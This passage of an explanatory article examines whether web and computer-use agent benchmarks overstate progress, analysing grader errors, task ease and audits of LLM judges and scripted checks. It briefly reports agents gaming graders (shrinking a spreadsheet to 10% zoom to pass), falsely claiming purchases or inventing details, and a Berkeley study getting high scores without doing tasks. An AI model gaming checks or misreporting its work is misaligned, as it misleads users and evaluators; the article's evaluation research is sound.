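# Do web and computer-use benchmarks overstate the real-world progress of AI agents?

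## What the benchmarks test and how a score is produced

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a website or a computer by clicking, typing or running code. A web agent works inside a browser, where it might search a shop, fill in a form or book a table. A computer-use agent can use the whole desktop, so it can also edit a spreadsheet, move files or change an email program's settings. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a grader, which is the program or person that decides whether the agent completed each task. The success rate is the share of tasks the grader counts as completed.

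Success rates on web and computer-use benchmarks have climbed steeply since 2024, but researchers disagree about what this means. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that agents with reported success rates close to 90% on one popular benchmark did far worse on a wider set of live websites. To judge this claim, it helps to know how benchmarks test agents and calculate their scores.

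### One task from instruction to verdict

A team led from the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example of an OSWorld task in its review of the benchmark: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent gets this instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset after every attempt. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and has a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint.

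*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt as a loop that then begins. The agent receives an observation, which is a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen, and exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers. The agent replies with an action, such as a right-click on a certain pixel or a key combination. The machine carries out the action, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. The full record of one attempt, with its actions and screenshots, is called a trajectory.

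A scaffold is the software that connects the model to the machine and supplies the model's instructions, tools and view of the screen. Scaffolds differ a lot. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a variant of the benchmark, gives agents ready-made commands in addition to the mouse and keyboard. It includes one agent's trajectory on what looks like the same slide task, worded differently. The agent took eight actions, none of them a click. It requested the number of slides, then sent a command to duplicate the last one with a wrong target position, and the command failed. It counted the slides again, repeated the failed command, corrected the position, copied both slides, saved the file and declared success.

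OSWorld uses scripted checks, which are programs that determine success by inspecting an answer, a web address, a page element or a file. Once the agent stops, the testing software brings the right window to the front, saves the file if necessary, fetches it and runs the check the designers chose for that task. For office tasks, according to the longer version of the paper, *OSWorld* (2024), the check mostly compares the final file with a reference file, or looks up a particular property such as the page style. The score is 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction in between if the check allows partial success. Only the end state counts, so the two failed commands don't lower the agent's score.

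This request leaves the order of the copies open, while the reworded version specifies slide A, slide B, copy of A, copy of B. An agent that placed each copy right after its original would satisfy the first wording, but a script that compares the result with a single reference file could still mark it as a failure.

Other checks are simpler. In a copy of the task files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, one task is to make VLC the default video player, and the script only checks whether VLC is the system's default. Another is to convert a raw image to JPEG in the image editor GIMP. The file marks this task as infeasible, so the agent passes only by answering that it can't be done. OSWorld has 30 such tasks.

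### Four benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up again and again in the argument about web and computer-use agents.

| Benchmark | Setting | Size | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Offline: saved copies of web pages | 2,350 tasks | Match with a recorded human solution |
| WebArena | Sandboxed: working replicas of websites | 812 tasks from 241 templates | Scripted checks |
| WebVoyager | Live: real public websites | 15 websites | LLM judge |
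| OSWorld | Sandboxed: a virtual machine | 369 tasks | Scripted checks |

Mind2Web is easy to run and repeat because it uses saved pages, which never change. But the agent can't explore. As Xue and colleagues point out, it can only follow the path a human annotator recorded, and an agent that would have reached the same result by another route gets no credit.

WebArena runs agents on replicas of websites, so they can make mistakes and recover without placing fake orders at real shops. But a full copy of a modern website is very hard to build, so the variety of sites is small. The tasks are also less varied than their total of 812 might imply, because they come from 241 templates with different details filled in.

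WebVoyager tests agents on live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. One task that OpenAI has used as an illustration asks the agent to take a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and report its score. A fixed answer key is of little use there, so WebVoyager relies on an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. This judge sees all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of its actions. A language model also helped write most of the tasks. The designers adapted some from Mind2Web and prompted a model to generate more.

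OSWorld took the most labour to build of the four. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on its tasks and 134 evaluation functions. Of the tasks, 268 stay within one application and 101 need several. Most are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task needs six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands), and only about 12% need more than 20.

### The rise in scores

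By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores near 90% on WebVoyager. OpenAI reported 87% for its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its Operator product, but described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple. It reported 58.1% for the same agent on WebArena.

WebArena scores then rose too. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 71.6% for a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, which put it at the top of the leaderboard in January 2026. That is still below the 88% that students scored on a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. Much of the system's score came from its scaffold, which has separate modules for planning, locating items on the screen, checking for errors and summarising. The team's trained model scored 38.1% on its own, even counting a task as completed if any one of five tries succeeded.

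Scores have risen most on OSWorld. In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. Xie and colleagues concluded, correctly at the time, that models were far from able to serve as computer assistants.

In July 2025 the benchmark's makers fixed many tasks and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. The project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, lists official results separately from self-reported ones. A result is official if the team ran the agent itself or received the trajectories from an institution it trusts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The first system on it to beat the human figure is from December 2025 and scored 72.6%. That system made ten attempts at each task and chose among them; with one attempt per task, the same framework scored 66.0%. Models first passed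 the human figure without such help in April 2026. As of August 7, 2026, the best system had scored 90.2% and the best single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 86.0%.

The human score of 72.36% is a useful reference point, but it doesn't measure what a practised office worker can do, so beating it means less than it sounds. The people tested were computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or the applications, some of which, such as GIMP, take getting used to. Nobody analysed why they failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of vague instructions, limited motivation and broken tasks. The students also took the 2024 version, while the agents that beat them took the repaired one, on which people would probably score higher too.

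### Three meanings of "overstate"

People who say that benchmarks overstate progress may mean that graders pass failed attempts, that the tasks are easier or tidier than real use, or that rising scores exaggerate how much agents have improved. These claims are separate and need different evidence. For example, a benchmark can grade trivial tasks accurately, and agents can improve even when the grader makes mistakes.

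A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader counts as a success. In one OSWorld task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that an agent could pass by shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10%, because the script checks only that the zoom level has dropped from 260%. A false negative is a successful attempt that the grader counts as a failure. Another task asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be noon, which the user never mentioned.

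The evidence that bears on this claim is a recount: people read the trajectories, decide for themselves and compare their verdicts with the grader's. It matters which way the errors run, and also how good the agent is. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, and b the share of successful attempts that it fails. Then

reported success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

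Suppose, for illustration, that a and b are both 10%. An agent that completes 10% of the tasks then gets a reported score of 18%, and one that completes 90% gets 82%. The grader overstates the weak agent's success rate and understates the strong agent's, so a true rise of 80 percentage points is reported as 64. Finding errors in a grader therefore doesn't prove that progress is smaller than it looks. For grader errors to overstate progress, false positives would have to become more common as agents improve, which could happen if developers train agents against the grader.

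To test whether benchmark tasks are easier or tidier than real use, researchers can keep the agent and change the tasks. In 2024, Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which an agent succeeded 50.79% of the time, then moved the application window, shrank it, or cluttered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell to between 15.04% and 36.5%, depending on the disturbance, even though moving a window doesn't make the task itself harder. The result can't be carried over from 2024 models to current ones, but the method is sound. Longer tasks are another way to test the same claim. In OSWorld 2.0, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

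Benchmark scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with a better model. Epoch AI warns that repairs to faulty tasks make later agents look better than earlier ones. Raising the step limit can also increase scores. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Agents may also have practised in the test environment. Ant Group trained its model partly on its own installation of WebArena, alongside live websites, so some of its WebArena score may reflect familiarity with the benchmark's replica sites.

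The best evidence on this claim would come from testing old and new models on identical tasks, with the same scaffold and limits, and then on new tasks that no developer has seen. The official OSWorld-Verified results come fairly close to the first of these comparisons. With 100 steps and no extra code-running tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, scored 35.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the task instructions had changed again between the July 2025 repair and its own review. Even if every change had turned an impossible task into a solved one, that would explain about 10 of the 50 points gained, so most of the rise on this benchmark looks real.

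A higher OSWorld score may reflect better programming as much as better handling of menus and buttons. By Epoch AI's count, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short Python programs. The difference won't matter to someone who only wants a spreadsheet filled in, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs an agent to operate an old accounting program that can only be used through its menus.

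A benchmark can also understate ability. False negatives lower the score, as does a step limit that cuts off an agent on its way to the answer. The choice of software can too. OSWorld runs on Linux with LibreOffice, while most people use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI notes that if developers train their agents mainly for the popular programs, OSWorld scores may lag behind what the agents can do on an ordinary office computer, though it suspects the effect is small.

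## The 2025 test on live websites and the scores since

Xue and colleagues built their test from Mind2Web, an older offline benchmark of saved pages with a large stock of tasks that crowdworkers wrote for real websites. They checked a random sample of 650 tasks to see how many still worked on the live web. Although Mind2Web had come out only in 2023, 47% of the sampled tasks either were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions.

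The new set, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The team took 167 unchanged from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from an earlier live adaptation and wrote 75 for high-traffic sites. One task is to find the price of sending a three-pound package by FedEx from one zip code to another. Another is to find the most-discussed open issue in the week's top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the published examples require the agent to find or display something, though one is to make a meme with a frog in it. The team left out tasks with ambiguous wording and websites whose bot protection blocked agents.

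Difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones eleven or more. Every run began at a given website, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google Search. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that maintains the benchmark, explains on its leaderboard that an agent starting from Google may end up on a different website where the task is easier or harder. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements.

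### Results for the six agents

| Agent | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0% |

With 300 tasks, chance can move a score by about five points either way. The four agents near 30% are effectively tied, and Operator's lead over Claude could be luck. The drops from the agents' WebVoyager scores are far too large for chance to explain. Operator fell from a reported 87% to 61%, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, fell from 89% to 30%. In a blog post about the study, Xue and colleagues mentioned Browser Use's 89% as one of the reasons people at a December 2024 conference were predicting a "year of agents".

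They also stressed that most of the agents did no better than SeeAct, which some of the same researchers had released in early 2024. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it sounds. In the test, SeeAct ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, the same model that powered Browser Use and Agent-E. So the tie suggests that newer scaffolds had added little, at least on these tasks. It can't show that models had stopped improving, and the study's own numbers suggest the opposite. Claude's computer-use agent scored 29.0% with a model from October 2024 and 56.3% with one from February 2025. That is close to a doubling in four months, in a paper called *An Illusion of Progress?*

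Longer tasks were much harder for every agent. The average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and 43% of the hard ones, the latter figure according to *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks*, a post by TinyFish, a competing developer. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, so Operator's overall lead came entirely from the longer ones. But the conditions weren't equal, because the researchers saved money by stopping Claude 3.7 after 50 steps and turning off its extended reasoning, while Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots and sometimes worked for 44 minutes.

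Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, and navigation errors another 19.6%. Asked to browse used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012. In another task it failed to set a slider for flight arrival times. It could also correct its own mistakes, as when it picked blue blazers on a clothing site and then switched to the black ones the task specified. A shopper might not mind a few extra cars in the list, but someone who has delegated the search and never looks at the filter could easily be misled.

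### The agent that only searched Google

To find out why WebVoyager scores were so high, the team built an agent that only wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It succeeded on 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, which the researchers graded by hand. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web it succeeded 22 times, completing nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The shortcut therefore worked about as often on WebVoyager as a whole as it did on the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

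This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because the agent and its method stay the same while the tasks change. It shows that about half of WebVoyager's tasks don't require an agent to operate a website. It doesn't show that Operator or Browser Use took the shortcut, and the shortcut can't explain the whole fall in scores. Even if Browser Use's agent had solved all 51 of the easy-to-search tasks in every 100, it would have needed 38 of the other 49, or 78%, to reach 89%. An agent that completed 78% of the tasks that need navigation should score well above 30% on the new set, unless the new tasks were much harder in other ways or the 89% was wrong.

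Easier tasks and a lenient grader could both have raised Browser Use's score on WebVoyager. The new tasks cover 136 websites, compared with WebVoyager's 15, and the new rules bar agents from using Google. The researchers also limited Browser Use to 25 steps per task. People graded the new runs, while Browser Use's 89% came from WebVoyager's LLM judge, which tends to accept false claims in an agent's final answer. The drop from 89% to 30% is the combined effect of all these changes. Separating them would require running the same agents again on WebVoyager with human graders, then introducing the other changes one at a time. Xue and colleagues instead compared their results with the developers' published scores, so their study can't show how much of the gap is due to easier tasks and how much to a lenient grader.

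Some of the changes make the new test stricter than ordinary use. A person who asks for an airline's baggage allowance probably doesn't care whether the agent found it through Google. The ban on Google makes sense if the score is meant to measure how well an agent operates websites, but it makes the score a worse estimate of how many everyday tasks the agent can finish.

The choice of websites has the opposite effect, because the test leaves out sites with bot checks, where an agent that can't get past the check fails whatever its other skills. The test's dataset page, Hugging Face's *Online-Mind2Web*, records that in November 2025 the researchers replaced 36 tasks that had stopped working or whose websites had started to use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from bots. Even these scores are therefore probably too high for someone who wants an agent to work on any website, though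 there is no estimate in the study of how much.

### From 61% to 98%

Independent reruns by Princeton's HAL project are a poor guide to what the best agents of 2025 could do, though for a while they seemed to confirm the low scores. HAL runs many models through the same benchmarks, and its *Online Mind2Web* page lists 22 results, all with models from 2025. The best is 42.33%, for SeeAct with GPT-5. HAL used only two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. Its four results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie between 28.33% and 39.33%, whereas Xue and colleagues had got 56.3% from the same model with different software and human graders. The project has since stopped adding new models.

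The gap between the two benchmarks remains for weaker agents. MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model, completed 78.2% of WebVoyager's tasks and 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web's with one attempt per task. When the best of four attempts counted, it scored 94.7% and 60.5%. The same developers ran both benchmarks, so the 43-point gap on single attempts is better evidence than the original comparison that WebVoyager is easier.

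The top scores rose quickly. In November 2025, Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* reported that human graders scored the company's own web agent at 78.7% and the previous best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, at 69.0%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 using only screenshots of the websites, up from 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser.

That month Browser Use, the developer whose agent had dropped to 30%, announced a score of 97%. Müller describes the method in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. The company gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, access to its testing platform and had it repeatedly change the web agent's software, run the tests and read the failures. Each session ran 20 of these cycles, and many sessions ran in parallel. The biggest gain came when Claude Code enabled the web agent to write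 Python programs that read a page's underlying code, in addition to clicking and typing.

A loop like this can easily produce an agent that is good at the test and little else. Müller, the company's chief executive, acknowledges the risk and says most of the time between cycles went to rejecting fixes that worked for only one task. The loop used only part of the company's test data, and scores also rose on older datasets it had not used. Müller doesn't specify whether the part it used included any Online-Mind2Web tasks, which the OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on. The 97% also comes from an LLM judge that Browser Use built because it considers the benchmark's own judge unsuited to agents that write code.

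Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft did use the benchmark's own judge in *Webwright*. They gave models a terminal and let them write programs to control the browser. GPT-5.4 scored 86.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.7%. Both had up to 100 steps per task, but the second 50 added only three or four points, so the tighter step limits of 2025 probably explain little of the difference between those scores and these.

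By summer, human graders had confirmed scores as high as Browser Use's. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports a score of 97.3% for the company's next model. In August, Hark's agent Handoff led the human-graded track with 97.7%, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*.

| Agent | Reported | Success rate | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | April 2025 | 61.3% | The benchmark's authors |
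| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2025 | 69.0% | People |
| Navigator n1 (Yutori) | November 2025 | 78.7% | People |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 92.8% | Not disclosed |
| Browser Use Cloud | March 2026 | 97% | The developer's own LLM judge |
| Webwright with GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 86.7% | The benchmark's LLM judge |
| Navigator n1.5 (Yutori) | July 2026 | 97.3% | People |
| Handoff (Hark) | August 2026 | 97.7% | People |

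### Who pays for the grading

In 2025 the researchers graded the runs themselves. They have since outsourced the work to Careerflow, which sells human grading and data labelling to AI developers. Kohli (2026) announced the arrangement on July 1 in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, after the company and the researchers had worked on the process together for about six months.

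The agent's developer pays for the grading. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists a price of $3,500 for all 300 trajectories and $10 for each one after that. Kohli writes that the company has "no stake in your result", and the fee is the same whether an agent passes or fails. But a grader that depends on developers for repeat business has some reason to avoid a reputation for harshness. The OSU NLP Group, which created the benchmark, also now receives part of the fee as a donation each time a developer buys a full grading.

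None of this is evidence that the grades are wrong. Several reviewers look at each run, and the OSU NLP Group publishes human verdicts for each task, so outsiders can check them. Navigator n1.5's official score of 97.3% does call for some caution, because Yutori's own evaluation had given it 94.5%. When the official graders are more generous than the company selling the product, it would be good for a third party to regrade a sample. Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard appears to contain a mistake, because it gives a newer agent, ACT-2, the 57.3% that Yutori lists for its 2025 predecessor, ACT-1.

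Lenient human grading can't explain most of the rise, though, because scores from the benchmark's automatic judge also rose, from 58.3% for Operator in 2025 to 86.7% for Webwright in 2026. Webwright's developers told their agent to save screenshots at critical points for use in the automatic grading, which may have raised its score slightly.

The tasks also changed. Thirty-six were replaced in early November 2025 and another ten by January 2, 2026, so about 15% of the set changed within a few months. The replacements were meant to be equally difficult. Even if Operator had failed all 46 old tasks and Handoff had passed all 46 new ones, that would account for only 15 of the 36 points between them. The other 21 points would still reflect improvement on unchanged tasks, assuming the graders were equally strict.

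Scores may also have risen because developers have become familiar with these 300 public tasks. Yutori's results on other tests offer a partial check. Between its two models, the score rose by 18.6 points on Online-Mind2Web and by 16 points, from 72.0% to 88.0%, on Navi-Bench v2, a set of everyday consumer tasks. On a third benchmark, which uses simulated shops and travel sites, it rose only from 92.0% to 93.0%, but there was little room left to improve. This looks more like general improvement than memorised tasks, though the best evidence for it comes from Navi-Bench v2, which Yutori helped create.

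### Whether the rise refutes the paper

On the test that Xue and colleagues designed to be harder to fool, the best human-graded score rose from 61.3% to 97.7% in sixteen months. This rise refutes the broader reading that progress in web agents is mostly an artefact of lenient benchmarks, but the paper's finding about the agents of early 2025 still stands.

High scores also mean that the test can barely distinguish the best agents. Handoff's 97.7% corresponds to seven failures in 300 tasks, all of medium difficulty according to Careerflow's breakdown. Navigator n1.5 failed eight. A difference of one task doesn't show which agent is better, especially when some failures may have little to do with the agent. Müller attributes Browser Use's few remaining failures to unavailable websites, ambiguous instructions and pages that have changed since the benchmark's release. Yutori described its own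 result as essentially "solving" the benchmark.

Yu Su, one of the paper's two senior authors, wrote in the essay *Computer Use*, after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in 2025, that agents then scored around 30–60% on OSWorld, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web. Su described the tasks as mostly simple, far less sophisticated than what many real users would want, and estimated that many uses need a success rate of about 95% or more. Agents have since passed 95% on one of the three benchmarks, but given Su's description of the tasks, that doesn't settle whether they are reliable enough for the work people would like to hand over.

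Developers have also asked for harder tests. Müller's example is extracting 1,000 products from several websites, each with its own subpages, and comparing them. Online-Mind2Web promises to revise its simple tasks once scores saturate, but the latest change in its update log, from January 2026, replaced only one task.

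## Audits of the graders

Of the two automatic ways to grade agents, LLM judges tend to pass many failed attempts, and scripted checks tend to reject many successful ones.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Grading by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an LLM judge, called WebJudge, for Online-Mind2Web. A language model first reads the task and lists the requirements the agent has to meet, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps only those that reach a threshold, so that the evidence isn't lost among the many screenshots from a long run. Finally, it judges whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. The researchers left out the agent's final answer because some agents don't give one and because the answers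 often contain false claims.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The success rates WebJudge produced were slightly too low for all six agents, by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-4o instead, its rates were too high for all six, by 7.8 points on average.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader more often rejects successes or passes failures, but the published numbers are enough to calculate both error rates. On Operator's 300 runs, people counted 184 successes and WebJudge counted 175, and they disagreed on 49 runs. WebJudge must therefore have rejected 29 successful runs (a false negative rate of 16%) and passed 20 failed ones (a false positive rate of 17%). For the other five agents, the same calculation gives false negative rates of 24–31% and false positive rates of 5–10%.

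### The Microsoft and Browserbase audit

WebJudge did much worse in a later test. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human graders on 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, managed the human graders. WebJudge, again with o4-mini, passed 40% of the runs that the human graders failed and rejected 12% of the runs they passed. The published rates imply that the human graders counted 17 successes (16%) and WebJudge counted 51 (48%).

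The 40% figure is fairly reliable because it is based on 89 failed runs. The 12% figure is based on two rejected runs out of 17, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%.

The gap most likely arose because the two studies defined success differently, though they also used different agents and graders. Microsoft's graders had to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they counted invented details and unrequested purchases as failures. Xue's graders worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots. If an agent opened the right page but told the user the wrong price, Microsoft's graders would fail it, while WebJudge would miss the mistake because it doesn't read the answer. Fara-7B makes many mistakes like this. An automatic error analysis by Rosset and colleagues found about 0.9 hallucinations per run on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 0.4 for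 an agent using GPT-5. WebJudge may therefore be decent at testing whether an agent reached the right page, but poor at testing whether what it told the user was true.

Human graders don't always agree with each other either. Microsoft's graders agreed on 84 of the 106 runs (79%), while WebJudge agreed with their combined verdict on only 64%.

The graders also missed failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed them the reasoning of a new judge, the Universal Verifier, the graders changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly but chose a car that wasn't the cheapest on the list, and a grader who had seen the correct filters trusted the result. The graders may have simply deferred to the verifier in some of the 31 changes, but this one corrected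 a clear mistake. Similar mistakes could have raised the human-graded scores of 97% and above on Online-Mind2Web, where most runs presumably look just as methodical.

### What the errors do to a score

Putting Microsoft's error rates into the formula from the first section gives

reported success rate = 0.88p + 0.40(1 − p)

An agent that really completes 20% of the tasks would score about 50%, and one that completes 90% would score about 83%. A true improvement of 70 points would therefore look like 34. The judge's scores overstate an agent's success rate when the true rate is below 77%, where the two kinds of error cancel out, and understate it when the true rate is higher.

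The calculation wrongly assumes that error rates are the same for every agent. If WebJudge rejected 16% of every agent's successes, as it did with Operator, no agent could score above 84%. Webwright scored 86.7% with the same judge, so WebJudge must have rejected a smaller share of Webwright's successes.

Rosset and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own judges with the Universal Verifier on many more runs. This verifier writes a list of criteria from the task alone, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against those screenshots.

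| Agent | Benchmark | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5 | WebVoyager | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Fara-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5 | Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 48.6% |

These figures help to separate the effects of harder tasks and stricter grading, which the 2025 study couldn't do. Replacing WebVoyager's judge with the Universal Verifier lowers the GPT-5 agent's score by about 20 points, and moving to the new tasks lowers it by another 22. For Fara-7B, the drops are 37 and 22 points. Harder tasks and stricter grading therefore both explain the lower scores, and the weaker agent gained more from lenient grading. The gap between the two agents was 16 points under WebVoyager's judge and 33 under the Universal Verifier.

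On the 106 runs that people graded, the Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the failures but rejected 31% of the successes, so the GPT-5 agent's true success rates are probably higher than the last column shows. Another limitation is that Microsoft built both the verifier and Fara-7B.

### Agents that write code

Developers complain instead that judges working from screenshots miss real successes. Müller argues that agents now write programs, call other software directly and extract thousands of items, and that traditional judges mistake this for hallucination. For example, an agent can collect a thousand prices with a short program without showing most of them on the screen, so a judge that looks only at screenshots has no evidence that those prices are real.

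*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, tested a judge that can investigate after the agent stops, by looking at the screen or reading files and databases. On a set of Android phone tasks, the judge settled more cases when it could read stored data as well as the screen, without passing more failed attempts. On OSWorld, an ordinary judge that reviewed each run in a single pass accepted 27.9% of the attempts that the official script had failed, while the investigating judge accepted 13.9%. This kind of check works when the testers control the machine, but on the live web they can't open an airline's database to see whether a booking went through.

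Browser Use's own judge, an agent based on Anthropic's software, graded the runs in the loop that improved the web agent as well as the final test, where the web agent scored 97%. Using the same judge for both can inflate the final score even if everyone is honest. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep changes that exploit the judge's errors, and the judge will make the same errors on the final test. Müller writes that the company aligned the judge with human graders, but doesn't say how often they agree. The company did publish its prompts, results and verdicts, so outsiders can regrade the runs.

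### Scripted checks

Scripts have the opposite weakness. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had six experts review 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models, across five web benchmarks. The official scripts passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. The results for a sample of WebArena tasks show how much the grader matters:

| Model | Official script | Experts | GPT-4o as judge |
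|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 27.6% |

One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent could reply that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the script would fail it because it accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park". Errors like this don't affect all agents equally, so an agent that answers in full sentences could score lower than a worse one that gives terse answers. The script ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine points.

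The LLM judges in the study were too generous. None of the 12 exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts each one passed were failures. One task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that it had been purchased. According to Xue and colleagues, WebJudge later reached 82% precision on the same collection, but only by being strict. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 33.3% on WebArena, almost as far below the experts' figure as the script's score.

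The experts may also have been too generous. When Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that the experts had passed, they judged eight to be failures. If the same share of Claude's passed WebArena runs were failures, its success rate would fall from 55.1% to about 40%, still well above the script's 30.8%.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found errors in WebArena that raise scores rather than lower them. Some of its scripts only check whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent can pass while adding irrelevant information. For tasks that can't be done, WebArena uses an LLM judge, which accepted an empty reply as correct. The researchers estimate that these errors overstate performance by 1.4–5.2%. This doesn't contradict the experts' recount, because a benchmark can be too lenient on some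 tasks and too strict on others. For the agents that Lù and colleagues tested, the strictness had the larger effect.

Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release. This lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. The effect on its overall score was much smaller, since the 13 tasks are only 3.5% of the benchmark.

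In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley showed that an agent could get high scores on WebArena and OSWorld without doing the tasks. Buntz (2026) covered the project in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

The most recent audit of grading scripts, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined only attempts recorded as failed, 150 of them from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. The audit concluded that 23 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the task but the script had rejected it. In the other seven, the task itself was broken, such as an OSWorld task involving the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

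The 15.3% figure is rough. With 150 attempts, sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 22%. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% (one of the models) to 20.2% (one group of people). The sample contained no recorded successes, so it could reveal false negatives but not false positives. The audit shows that scripts wrongly fail a fair number of attempts, but not whether scores are too low overall.

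On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 recorded failures were graded incorrectly, even though these runs came from the repaired version of the benchmark. Such errors matter more as agents improve, because broken tasks that no agent can pass make up a growing share of the remaining failures. The best system scores 90.2%, and some of the missing 10 points are probably due to errors in the benchmark.

### Repairs and comparisons over time

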